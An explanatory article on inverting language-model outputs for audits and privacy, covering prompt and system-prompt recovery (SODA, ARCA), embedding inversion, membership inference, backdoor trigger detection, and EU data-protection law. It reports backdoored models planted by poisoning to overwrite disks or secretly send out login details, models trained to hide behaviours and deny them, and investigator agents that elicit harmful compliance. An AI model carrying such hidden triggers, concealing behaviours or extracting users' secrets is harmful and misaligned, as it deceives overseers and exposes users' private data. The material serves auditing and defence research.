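# Inverting AI model outputs: what it gives auditors and what it exposes

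## What it means to trace an output back to an input

Inversion means recovering a hidden input to an AI system from the system's output. A hidden input is text that shaped the output but that the person reading the output does not see, such as the instructions a company placed before a chatbot conversation or a customer's message that survives only as a row of numbers in a database. In a looser sense, the model's training texts are also hidden inputs, since they shaped every answer it produces. An investigator can use inversion to find out which instruction led to a harmful answer. A competitor can use the same method to copy a company's instructions, and a thief can use it to read private messages. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, see implications for both security and accountability.

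### From a prompt to an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the tokens it starts with are the prompt. The prompt passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token position. These lists are the model's internal activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that, in the design most chatbots use, the list at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. The list at the last position therefore depends on the whole prompt.

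From that last list the model computes a score for every token that could come next. Vocabularies run to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so this is a long list in its own right. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, the first work to recover prompts directly from such scores, write it as

$$\mathbf{v} = p(x_{T+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_T;\ \theta)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the tokens of the prompt, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and $\mathbf{v}$ holds one probability for each possible next token. Papers also work with "logits", the raw scores before the model rescales them to add up to one, and with "logprobs", the logarithms of the probabilities. These forms are closely related, and "next-token probabilities" will do for all of them.

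Software then builds the text one token at a time by picking a token, adding it to the end of the sequence and running the model again. It may always pick the most likely token or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can lead to different answers.

The prompt usually contains more than the user typed. The company or person that builds a product on a model, called the operator, writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids any discussion of current weather conditions. The likely reason is that customers might take a remark about the weather as advice on delays. Under the constitution, Claude should assume by default that users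 may be unable to see such instructions. A developer that publishes some of its system prompts may still withhold others. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* contains only one version of the core prompt for the company's chat apps, which applies in some chats with web search turned off.

### Embeddings and training data

An embedding is also a list of numbers, but a single list represents a whole text. OpenAI's small embedding model returns 1,536 numbers by default, whether the text is one word or ten pages. Related texts have lists that lie close together, which makes embeddings useful for search. A company can store an embedding of each old support ticket in a database, then compute one for a new customer's question and fetch the tickets whose embeddings are nearest. It stores the embeddings because recomputing them for every search would be slow and expensive. Many chatbots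 use the same method, with software that fetches the nearest documents and pastes them into the prompt.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports that people who build such systems commonly assume embeddings capture a text's meaning and discard its wording, so nobody could rebuild the original. An organisation may even delete the text and keep the embeddings to comply with rules against holding more personal data than it needs.

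Training data is the text a developer uses to set a model's weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the text. Because the text has shaped the weights, it can affect later outputs without appearing in the prompt. Developers often keep their training data private, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes their growing reluctance to disclose data and model design to competition.

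### What there is to recover

Someone who has a model's answer may want to recover the prompt behind it. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) treats the user's prompt and the operator's system prompt as separate targets because the attacker has different material to work with in each case. In the paper, the attacker seeking a user's prompt is one of several machines that share the work of running a model, and it has access to a single answer. An attacker seeking a system prompt only has to become a customer, ask the product many questions and collect the answers.

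Someone who holds an embedding can try to recover the text behind it without breaking into the company that made the embedding model. Elaasar and Lopes assume only that the attacker has obtained the list of numbers, perhaps from a database, a cache or the traffic between two services, and can send texts of their own to the same model for comparison. Any paying customer of a commercial model can send it texts in this way.

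In the remaining case, someone who already has a record, such as a novel or a patient's file, may want to know whether it was in a model's training data. Researchers call this membership inference. Unlike the other cases, it recovers no text, only a fact about the record. That fact can be sensitive. For example, if a developer trained a model only on the files of an HIV clinic, showing that a patient's file was in the training data amounts to revealing a diagnosis. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists membership inference among privacy attacks, alongside reconstruction of the data itself.

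### Why a one-word answer can give a prompt away

A hypothetical shop has a chatbot that answers "Yes" or "No", and a customer asks it whether the K2 kettle is safe. The system prompt may be a plain one, or it may contain an extra line about a product recall. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Extra line in the system prompt | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | All other tokens | Answer on screen |
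|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Yes |
| "Never mention the recall of the K2." | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | Yes |

The two prompts produce different probabilities, but if the software always picks the most likely token, the customer reads "Yes" either way and learns nothing about the extra line. If the service also returns its probabilities, anyone who can run the same model with both prompts will find that 0.88 fits the second and not the first.

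Showing only text doesn't fully solve the shop's problem either. If the software draws its answers at random, a customer can estimate how likely each answer is by asking the same question many times and counting the results. Distinguishing a 91% rate of "Yes" from an 88% rate, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes roughly 1,100 tries, which a script can easily run.

Real investigators have a harder job because they don't have two candidate prompts to choose between, and any number of unrelated prompts would also put 0.88 on "Yes". The length of the probability list helps them. Morris and colleagues tested how much information the list holds by replacing one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym. They then compared the next-token probabilities with and without the swap, at points further and further along in the text. On a measure that gives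 most weight to the most likely tokens, the difference could fade to nothing. When they compared the binary digits of the probabilities, a difference remained even far from the swap, much of it in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never produce. The list therefore also carries traces of words from much earlier in the text.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that distinct inputs leave distinct internal traces in a model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches an extension of this proof to outputs, arguing that under mild assumptions about how training starts and proceeds, two different prompts have zero chance of giving exactly the same next-token probabilities. The mathematics assumes numbers of unlimited precision, but computers round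 theirs, so the result gives strong reason to expect different outputs without guaranteeing them.

A unique answer may still be very hard to find. Several of the models that *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) set out to invert have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10<sup>47</sup> possible prompts of ten tokens, far too many to try. Morris and colleagues trained a second model on pairs of prompts and probabilities until it could propose a prompt for probabilities that were not in its training data. Skapars and colleagues use a search that starts from an uninformative guess and adjusts it step by step until the model's output for the guess matches the observed output.

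Text alone is a weaker clue, but still a useful one. Morris and colleagues give the example of the answer "Bogota", which suggests a question about the capital of Colombia. That guess may well be right in substance, but many wordings of the question lead to the same answer. Skapars and colleagues point out that inputs unrelated to the original can also produce the same output. An auditor who finds a prompt that reproduces a harmful answer therefore may not have found the prompt that caused it.

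### What counts as success

The strictest measure of recovery is exact match, the share of cases in which every token of the hidden input is recovered in the right order. Its definition varies slightly between papers. Elaasar and Lopes, for example, ignore differences in capitalization and stray spaces. Looser measures give credit for approximate recovery, based on how many tokens are in the right positions, how many words the recovered and original texts share, or how similar the two texts are in meaning.

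Neither kind of measure tracks what people care about. Suppose the hidden line is "Never mention the recall of the K2". If an investigator recovers "Do not talk about the K2 recall", the result scores zero on exact match even though it reveals the secret. "Never mention the recall of the K3" gets nearly every token right but names the wrong kettle. Elaasar and Lopes similarly warn that their own similarity scores do not show whether names, numbers or personal details were recovered. A thief after a card number needs only a handful of tokens, while an auditor who means to accuse an operator of hiding a recall needs the wording.

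Membership inference gives a yes or no answer, so a test is judged by how often it is wrong. Its false positive rate is the share of records outside the training data that it wrongly flags as having been in it. At a rate of 1 per cent, a publisher who tests 10,000 articles that no developer ever used will still get about 100 hits. Planting a canary in the data beforehand can give firmer evidence. A canary is a unique marker, such as an invented phrase, and if a model later produces it, the owner has good reason to think that the model was trained on the data.

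### Who can reach what

White-box access means access to a model's weights and internals, including activations, while black-box access means access only to its outputs. Usage varies for the cases in between. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to the logs, system prompts and document stores of a deployed product, without the weights of the underlying model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to internals, including log-probabilities. Skapars and colleagues, however, call a method black-box if it needs only the output logits. So "black-box" can mean access to text alone in one paper and to text plus fifty thousand numbers per token in another, and the kettle example suggests that this difference matters a lot.

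The model's own developer is usually the one with white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* associates grey-box access with a business that deploys someone else's model, and black-box access with a regulator or incident team that arrives after the fact. Outside auditors get the access the developer chooses to give them, which according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is often just the ability to send questions and read the answers.

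### Who has a secret, and who wants to look

Users have the most obvious secrets, since they type symptoms, passwords and draft contracts into chatbots. Operators have put work into their system prompts and don't want competitors to copy them, and some prompts may contain instructions that customers would object to. A third group is the people whose writing or records ended up in training data, many of whom never dealt with the developer.

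A developer with complete logs has little use for inversion on its own product because it can look up the prompt. It may still need inversion where no log exists. Skapars and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes vile text and falsely attributes it to a company's model, so the company has to search for any input that could have produced it. Outside auditors and regulators want to know why a product gave a harmful answer and whether the operator's explanation is true. Rights holders, such as authors and publishers, want to know whether a developer trained on their work. Thieves want secrets to use or sell, and a thief with a stolen database may well run the same software as an auditor with a court order.

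There are three views in the debate about what to do. Supporters of inversion as an audit tool want investigators to be able to use it, under controls, because it yields evidence that does not depend on trusting the company. Those who put privacy first want developers and operators to make hidden inputs as hard to recover as they can, because every method that works for an auditor also works against users and people in the training data. Advocates of disclosure want companies to open their instructions and training data to inspection, so that nobody has to reconstruct them from outputs.

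## The case for using inversion in audits

An investigator who has only a chatbot's harmful answer can't tell who or what is to blame for it. The user may have written a prompt to get round the model's safeguards, or the operator's system prompt may have asked for exactly this answer. A web page that the software pasted into the prompt may have contained a hidden instruction. Or somebody may have asked an innocent question and the model went wrong by itself. Each cause needs a different fix, so supporters of inversion conclude that the input is the first thing to find after an incident. Skapars and colleagues, in the 2025 workshop version of *GPT, But Backwards*, call this the "forensic problem" and distinguish it from ordinary auditing, which looks for bad behaviour that a model might show in future.

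Inversion also gives results that are easy to check. Anyone who can run the model can feed it the recovered prompt and compare the result with the output from the incident. This takes one run, even though finding the prompt may take hours of computing. If the next-token probabilities match too, the recovered prompt is almost certainly the real one, since Hu and colleagues argue that two different prompts practically never produce identical probabilities. Outsiders therefore have to take much less on trust than they would with a log from the company, which could be incomplete or edited.

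### Auditing as a search for inputs

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, were the first to treat an audit as a search problem of this kind. The auditor writes a score $\phi(x, o)$ that is high when a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together show the behaviour of concern, such as a harmless prompt followed by an abusive output. Software then looks for

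$$\max_{x,\,o}\ \phi(x, o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = o$$

where $f(x)$ is the text that the model produces from $x$ when it always picks the most likely token. The auditor can also fix $o$ in advance, and the audit then becomes an inversion: the software looks for a prompt that leads to one particular text. The search algorithm, ARCA, changes one token at a time. It ranks all possible replacements with a cheap estimate and runs the model only on the most promising ones.

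Jones and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 and GPT-J, models with 762 million and 6 billion parameters (the model's weights). The target outputs were abusive comments of one to three tokens from online discussions. The researchers didn't allow the prompt to share any token with the output, so the search couldn't succeed by getting the model to repeat the comment. ARCA usually failed on three-token comments. Some of these may be impossible to produce from any prompt, so the researchers also calculated success rates using only the comments that at least one method had produced. By that measure, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time with GPT-2, compared with 29% for the best older method. Many of the prompts it found were gibberish.

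A gibberish prompt proves that a model can produce an abusive sentence, but it is a poor guess at what somebody typed. *Was it Slander?* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exact inversion, which recovers the original prompt, from weak inversion, which finds any prompt that makes the output at least as likely as the original did. In one example, a jumble of unrelated words and symbols made GPT-2 produce "Your face is ugly" with a probability of 0.39, whereas a plain request for an insult gave that sentence a probability of practically zero.

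Weak inversion succeeded in 99% of cases when the search started from a copy of the output, mostly by adding text that made the model repeat what it had just read. Exact inversion never succeeded, even after 40 hours of searching. An investigator therefore learns little from the mere existence of a prompt that produces a harmful text, since such a prompt nearly always exists.

### How SODA looks for the original prompt

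In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars and colleagues returned to exact inversion with more evidence to work from, namely the model's next-token probabilities. Their method, SODA (short for Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam), looks for the prompt $x'$ with the smallest mismatch

$$\Phi(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(\,p(\cdot \mid x', y_{<i}),\ p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\,\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $y_{<i}$ stands for the output tokens before position $i$, each $p$ is a full list of next-token probabilities, and $d$ measures how far apart two lists are. The search needs only the probabilities that $x$ produced and a copy of the model to try candidates on, not $x$ itself.

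There are 10<sup>47</sup> possible prompts of ten tokens, far too many to try them all. In many problems of this size, software makes a small change to its guess, checks whether the match improves and continues in the better direction. Text does not allow small changes, because no token is halfway between "kettle" and "toaster". SODA avoids this problem by putting a weighted blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary at each position of the prompt. A language model can process such a blend because it first turns each token into a list of numbers, and these lists can be averaged.

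The search starts with equal weights. SODA then calculates how slightly increasing each weight would change the mismatch, adjusts all the weights accordingly and repeats. A blend could match the observed probabilities without corresponding to any real text, so after each step the software takes the token with the largest weight at every position, runs the model on that text and stops if the mismatch is zero, apart from rounding error.

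The main danger is that the search gets stuck on a wrong blend that no small change improves. To avoid this, SODA keeps pulling the weights back towards an even blend, regularly discards the running averages that guide its steps, and occasionally restarts from random weights. Without the pull towards an even blend, the success rate on the main test fell from 79.5% to 20.0%, and without the resets it fell to 44.2%.

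### How much SODA recovers

The main test used 10,000 strings of random tokens, 1,000 for each length from one to ten. SODA recovered 79.5% of the strings exactly from the full list of probabilities for a single output token. The best earlier method recovered 19.7%, and ARCA recovered 10.1%. Random strings are a hard test because the search can't rely on patterns of ordinary language.

The 79.5% is an average over all ten lengths for TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The rates for other models and for particular lengths are quite different.

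| Model | Parameters | Vocabulary | 2 tokens | 5 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens | Average, 1 to 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 50,257 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 85 million | 50,257 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 61.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 50,257 | 100.0% | 92.2% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 151,936 | 96.2% | 67.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 49.3% |
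| Qwen-2.5 | 3 billion | 151,936 | 99.6% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 42.7% |

The two GPT-2 models have almost the same average although one is nearly 18 times larger, so size alone does not protect a model. A larger vocabulary seems to matter more, and length matters most. Larger models also take longer to search. The longest searches on the 3-billion-parameter model took about 25 minutes per prompt.

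Natural language is easier to recover. On the small model, SODA recovered 95.7% of inputs from children's stories like those in the model's training data and 87.6% of inputs from Reddit comments. Skapars and colleagues suspect that a model's probabilities carry more information about the kind of text it learned from. With 100 parallel attempts per input, SODA also recovered some natural sentences of up to 17 tokens. One was a Reddit user's remark, "But I was hoping some people more knowledgeable than myself could help".

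All these figures depend on the probabilities. When SODA had only 25 tokens of output text, it recovered 3.6% of the random strings.

### Backdoors, disputed outputs and personal data

Skapars and colleagues tried three practical uses, the first of which was finding backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. The researchers used a 1.4-billion-parameter model in which the organisers of a 2023 competition had planted backdoors. SODA found six of the triggers exactly, in under 1,000 steps each. Some were strings of five unrelated words and others were random letters and digits, so no tester would have guessed them. One made the model write a command that overwrites a computer's disk, and another made it propose asking all of the user's contacts for money.

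This is good evidence that SODA can find an input unlike anything a person would write. Skapars and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and do not report how many triggers they tried to recover, so the six that SODA found do not give a success rate. SODA also used the probabilities that the model produces when the trigger is present. An investigator would have those only if somebody had recorded them during an attack, and that person could have recorded the prompt as well.

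The second use was checking whether a model produced an output that someone attributes to it. If SODA finds a prompt whose probabilities match exactly, the output is almost certainly genuine. In the tests with full probabilities, SODA never reported a match for a wrong prompt, even when the researchers set it to search for a prompt of the wrong length.

Clearing a company is much harder than confirming an accusation. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, so if it finds nothing in that time, a four-token prompt probably isn't the explanation, but a 40-token prompt still could be. The accuser is also likely to supply a screenshot, which contains no probabilities. When SODA had only ten tokens of output text, nearly half of the prompts it found that fit the text were not the original, even though the originals had at most three tokens. These wrong matches disappeared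 at 50 tokens, so a long quotation can identify a very short prompt if the search finds one.

The third use was a privacy attack. Skapars and colleagues ran SODA on 5,000 invented messages of 15 to 24 tokens, which contained about 20,000 tokens of personal data such as names, passwords and identity card numbers. SODA put 139 of those tokens (0.7%) in the right place, including nine from passwords and 15 from identity card numbers. It recovered no message in full. An attacker would struggle to use the fragments, because without an exact match they couldn't tell which tokens were right. Skapars and colleagues think that only someone with a very large collection of outputs could threaten users this way.

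The figure is low because the messages are long, and an improvement that let auditors recover longer prompts would help attackers just as much. Skapars and colleagues acknowledge that both groups could use their work, and they advise companies to restrict access to probabilities. An outside auditor investigating an incident would then lose the data SODA needs.

SODA also needs the model's weights. Developers have them but can usually consult their logs instead, so the method is more useful for models whose weights anyone can download. People run these models on their own computers, where the developer keeps no logs, and an outside investigator can get the same weights. The investigator still has to guess the length of the prompt or run a separate search at each length. Unless the investigator already knows the system prompt, SODA would have to recover it along with the user's question, and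 most system prompts are far longer than 17 tokens.

### Recovering triggers from larger models

Backdoors are the clearest case where logs can't replace inversion, since a trigger that nobody has used yet appears in no log. The threat is growing as companies let models act on computers. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes tampering with 0.1% of a model's pretraining text to plant a backdoor. The backdoor survived all later training and made the finished agent run a malicious command whenever the trigger appeared. The agent was as capable as before on ordinary inputs.

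The competition that supplied SODA's test model shows how hard this is without probabilities. Participants received the model and the harmful outputs, and had to identify the trigger for each. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that recovering the planted triggers was much harder than finding other inputs with the same effect. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best run found prompts that produced the harmful output 98.7% of the time, but they scored 0.167 out of 1 for resemblance to the real triggers. Randomly picked sentences scored 0.14.

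Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, made more progress by taking a different route. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs neither the trigger nor the harmful output in advance. It relies on the tendency of models with backdoors to memorise the examples that planted them. The scanner has the model generate text under 510 different settings and collects phrases that keep recurring. It then looks for signs that one of these phrases is a trigger:

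- The model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- Its output becomes less random.
- The answer it would normally give becomes unlikely.

Finally, the scanner puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and it usually recovered the trigger almost verbatim. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the trigger was present. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few clean models tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. That would be a serious problem for anyone scanning a public library of thousands of models.

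The scanner benefits from triggers being imprecise. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful behaviour. In one of the insecure-code models, Microsoft's scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original. A partial or substitute trigger is therefore enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model is safe to use, but tracing the attacker requires the real one. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a separate verification step to tell real triggers from strings with similar effects.

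Attackers can also choose triggers that don't depend on an odd phrase. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent built to secretly send out login details when the system date is in 2026, while its visible answers stay the same. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting while the scanner uses 510, so it was not a full trial of the scanner, but it suggests that a method based on recurring phrases will have trouble when there is no fixed phrase to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and notes that it works best on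 backdoors with a fixed response.

Auditors can also look for a backdoor without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a model's weights with those of the trusted model it came from and calculates how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary. Some tokens score highly after any extra training, so Khilar also scores several harmless versions of the model and looks for a token whose score in the suspect model stands out from its scores in those versions. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. An auditor can then try likely ways to complete the trigger.

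This success depends on the attacker not knowing about the test. When Khilar trained backdoors to keep this score low, the method failed on all eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The main experiments used models with well under a billion parameters. Khilar also cites cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. These proofs don't cover an attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data, as in Khilar's experiments.

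### Finding a prompt that works

Searching for any prompt that produces a given behaviour has scaled further than searching for the original prompt. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, the investigator, to write prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour. They collected the target model's answers to ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its answer. They then rewarded it for prompts that made the desired answer more likely and, in later rounds, penalised it for strategies it had already used.

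With 25 attempts per request, the investigator got Llama-3.1 8B to comply with all 50 harmful requests in a standard test. The same prompts worked for 98% of the requests on a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, and for up to 28% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which had been open to inspection. Unlike ARCA's gibberish, the prompts are in natural language, so an auditor can often see why they work.

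For an investigator who has only a text, the mathematics behind this method suggests a more careful kind of evidence than a single recovered prompt. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a prompt $x$ led to an output $y$ is

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The first factor is how likely the model is to give that output after the prompt, and the second is how likely anyone was to write the prompt. Li and colleagues show that one version of their training goal would make the investigator propose prompts in proportion to the product of the two. The investigator would then produce a range of plausible explanations and rarely suggest gibberish. In their experiments, they chose settings that put more weight on getting the output, which suits searching for weaknesses better than reconstructing what happened.

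An auditor often doesn't know which behaviour to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case on 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% when the agent had a tool that wrote many varied openings and let the model continue them.

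Tools that read or changed the model's internal activations did worse than this, although some beat ordinary chat on the easier models. SODA requires white-box access, but an auditor looking for unknown problems in a large model may gain more from sending it better prompts. The 58.0% figure also allows nine wrong guesses for every right one, so someone still needs to test each suspicion on the agent's list.

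## The case for keeping hidden inputs private

Inversion often exposes people who are not under suspicion. An investigator who recovers the prompts behind a chatbot's harmful answers is investigating the company but reads its users' messages. An auditor who checks whether a model was trained on stolen medical files learns something about the patients as well as the developer. Those who put privacy first therefore object to inversion by honest investigators as well as by thieves, because both take information from people who never agreed to share it.

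### Whose secrets they are

People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor, a lawyer or nobody. A user may paste in a biopsy report and ask what it means, or ask for help with a letter dismissing an employee. The letter contains private information about the employee, who may not know that the conversation took place. A user who agrees to an audit can't agree for the other people mentioned in the prompt.

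The same material ends up in embedding databases. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) give the example of patient notes in a medical search system, and cite earlier work that recovered most of the wording of short texts. They also point out that people differ in what they may most want to hide, such as a health condition, political views or a relationship. An auditor who promises to ignore the sensitive parts therefore has to guess which parts those are.

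SODA recovered very little of the personal data in longer messages, but other or later methods might recover more. A thief can keep stolen records until a better method appears, and a victim can't change a diagnosis the way they could change a leaked password.

Operators have commercial reasons for secrecy. Under the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, a company can protect information that is valuable because it is secret, if it takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A system prompt that took months to refine may well qualify. Operators also have security reasons. A bank may tell its chatbot to pass a conversation to a human when it sees certain signs of fraud, and a fraudster who read the list would avoid them. Some instructions also look worse out of context. A customer who saw only that an airline's chatbot was banned from discussing the weather might suspect a cover-up.

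Still, the operator's claim is weaker than the user's. An operator may lawfully keep its instructions secret, but it has no general right to stop others from working them out. The same directive generally lets people study and test a product on the market, unless a contract restricts this.

People in the training data have the least say. Developers collect much of this data by scraping, which means copying public web pages automatically, without asking those people's permission. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, wants authorities to consider, among other things, whether these people know that their personal data is online at all. For example, a former partner may have posted someone's name and illness on a forum. The person named has no account or contract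 with the developer that they could cancel.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the principle behind these complaints in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). In her theory, information that people share can still be private, because each setting has its own norms about where the information may go next. Five things define a flow of information: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves. Changing any of them can violate the norm. A patient expects a doctor to discuss test results with a specialist. If the doctor gives the same results to the patient's employer, the patient can object, even though the results are accurate and nobody stole them.

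Inversion changes who receives the information and usually the terms on which they receive it. A user who pastes in a biopsy report wants it explained. An auditor who recovers the report to check on the operator has moved it into a different setting, and good intentions don't change what the user agreed to. The theory also explains why "it was already on the internet" is a poor defence of scraping. Anyone can read a support forum for alcoholics, but the people who post there are writing for other members.

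The audit also turns a row of numbers in a database into readable text on another organisation's computer, where someone can steal or leak it. If the company had deleted the original to hold less personal data, the auditor has undone the deletion.

### When a model counts as anonymous

European law makes much of this a legal duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. If a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, though it still applies to the messages that users type. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), even unlawful collection of the training data should not make it unlawful to run such a model.

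In September 2024, the Irish privacy authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether AI models trained on personal data count as anonymous. In an opinion adopted that December, the EDPB concluded that not all such models do, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. Authorities therefore have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The EDPB does not set a percentage for "insignificant".

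The likelihood of extracting personal data has to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. If a model has memorised one person's phone number and someone can extract it with reasonable effort, the model fails the test. Authorities should also consider outsiders who were never supposed to have access, and people with direct access to the model. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving out addresses doesn't protect them from someone with a copy of the weights. If an authority can't confirm from a developer's documents that the safeguards were effective, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

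What counts as reasonable effort depends on cost, time, and what other information and technology are available. A model can therefore stop being anonymous when somebody publishes a better attack, even if its weights haven't changed. The EDPB names membership inference and model inversion among the attacks that developers could test against, and warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that attack. Privacy law therefore creates work for people who know how to run these attacks, and anyone who takes the EDPB's opinion seriously will want the methods to remain available but be kept away from other people's data.

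### Personal for one holder and not for another

The EDPB's opinion is about models. For stored embeddings, the more useful authority is a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice from 4 September 2025. The case arose after the bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names.

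*Between nuance and caution*, by Stalla-Bourdillon, describes how little Deloitte could do with the comments. The SRB had filtered and generalised them to remove duplicates, so Deloitte couldn't tell whether one person or several had made a given comment. It also had no access to the registration data that would have linked the codes to people. Some of those people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB challenged the decision in court.

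In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the recipient can't identify anyone, the same data may be personal for the sender but not for the recipient. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that this is true only while the recipient cannot "lift" the pseudonymisation. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls this the relative approach. The EDPB has since adopted it in draft guidelines on anonymisation, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, reads the draft as letting the same data be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use.

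On other points the court sided with the EDPS. It held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it, which would cover much of what people type into chatbots. It also held that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, so the SRB's duty to inform people did not depend on whether Deloitte could later identify anyone.

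### What an inversion tool changes

The judgment concerned coded comments, but its reasoning also applies to embeddings. Suppose a clinic turns its patient notes into embeddings and stores them with a hosting company. The embeddings are personal data for the clinic because it has the notes. The hosting company has only rows of numbers, and if it has no realistic way to read them or link them to anyone, it can argue that they are not personal data in its hands.

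Suppose a company holds a database of embeddings made from patient records and cannot identify the patients. It then acquires an inversion tool that turns one of the rows back into "Mrs Byrne, 54, of Mill Road, positive biopsy". The database hasn't changed, but the company can now identify patients. It therefore holds personal data about their health, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other kinds, and it needs a legal ground for keeping and using the embeddings. An auditor who already has the tool is in the same position as soon as they receive a copy of the database. A draft recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) followed similar logic, under which information becomes personal data for a third party who receives it and has reasonable means of identifying the person.

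Recovered text doesn't always identify someone, however. If the tool returns only "patient reports a mild cough", the company needs other information to tell who the patient is. The legal test also depends on the means a holder is *reasonably likely* to use, so a company probably couldn't keep its embeddings outside the GDPR by declining to install a cheap tool that anyone can download.

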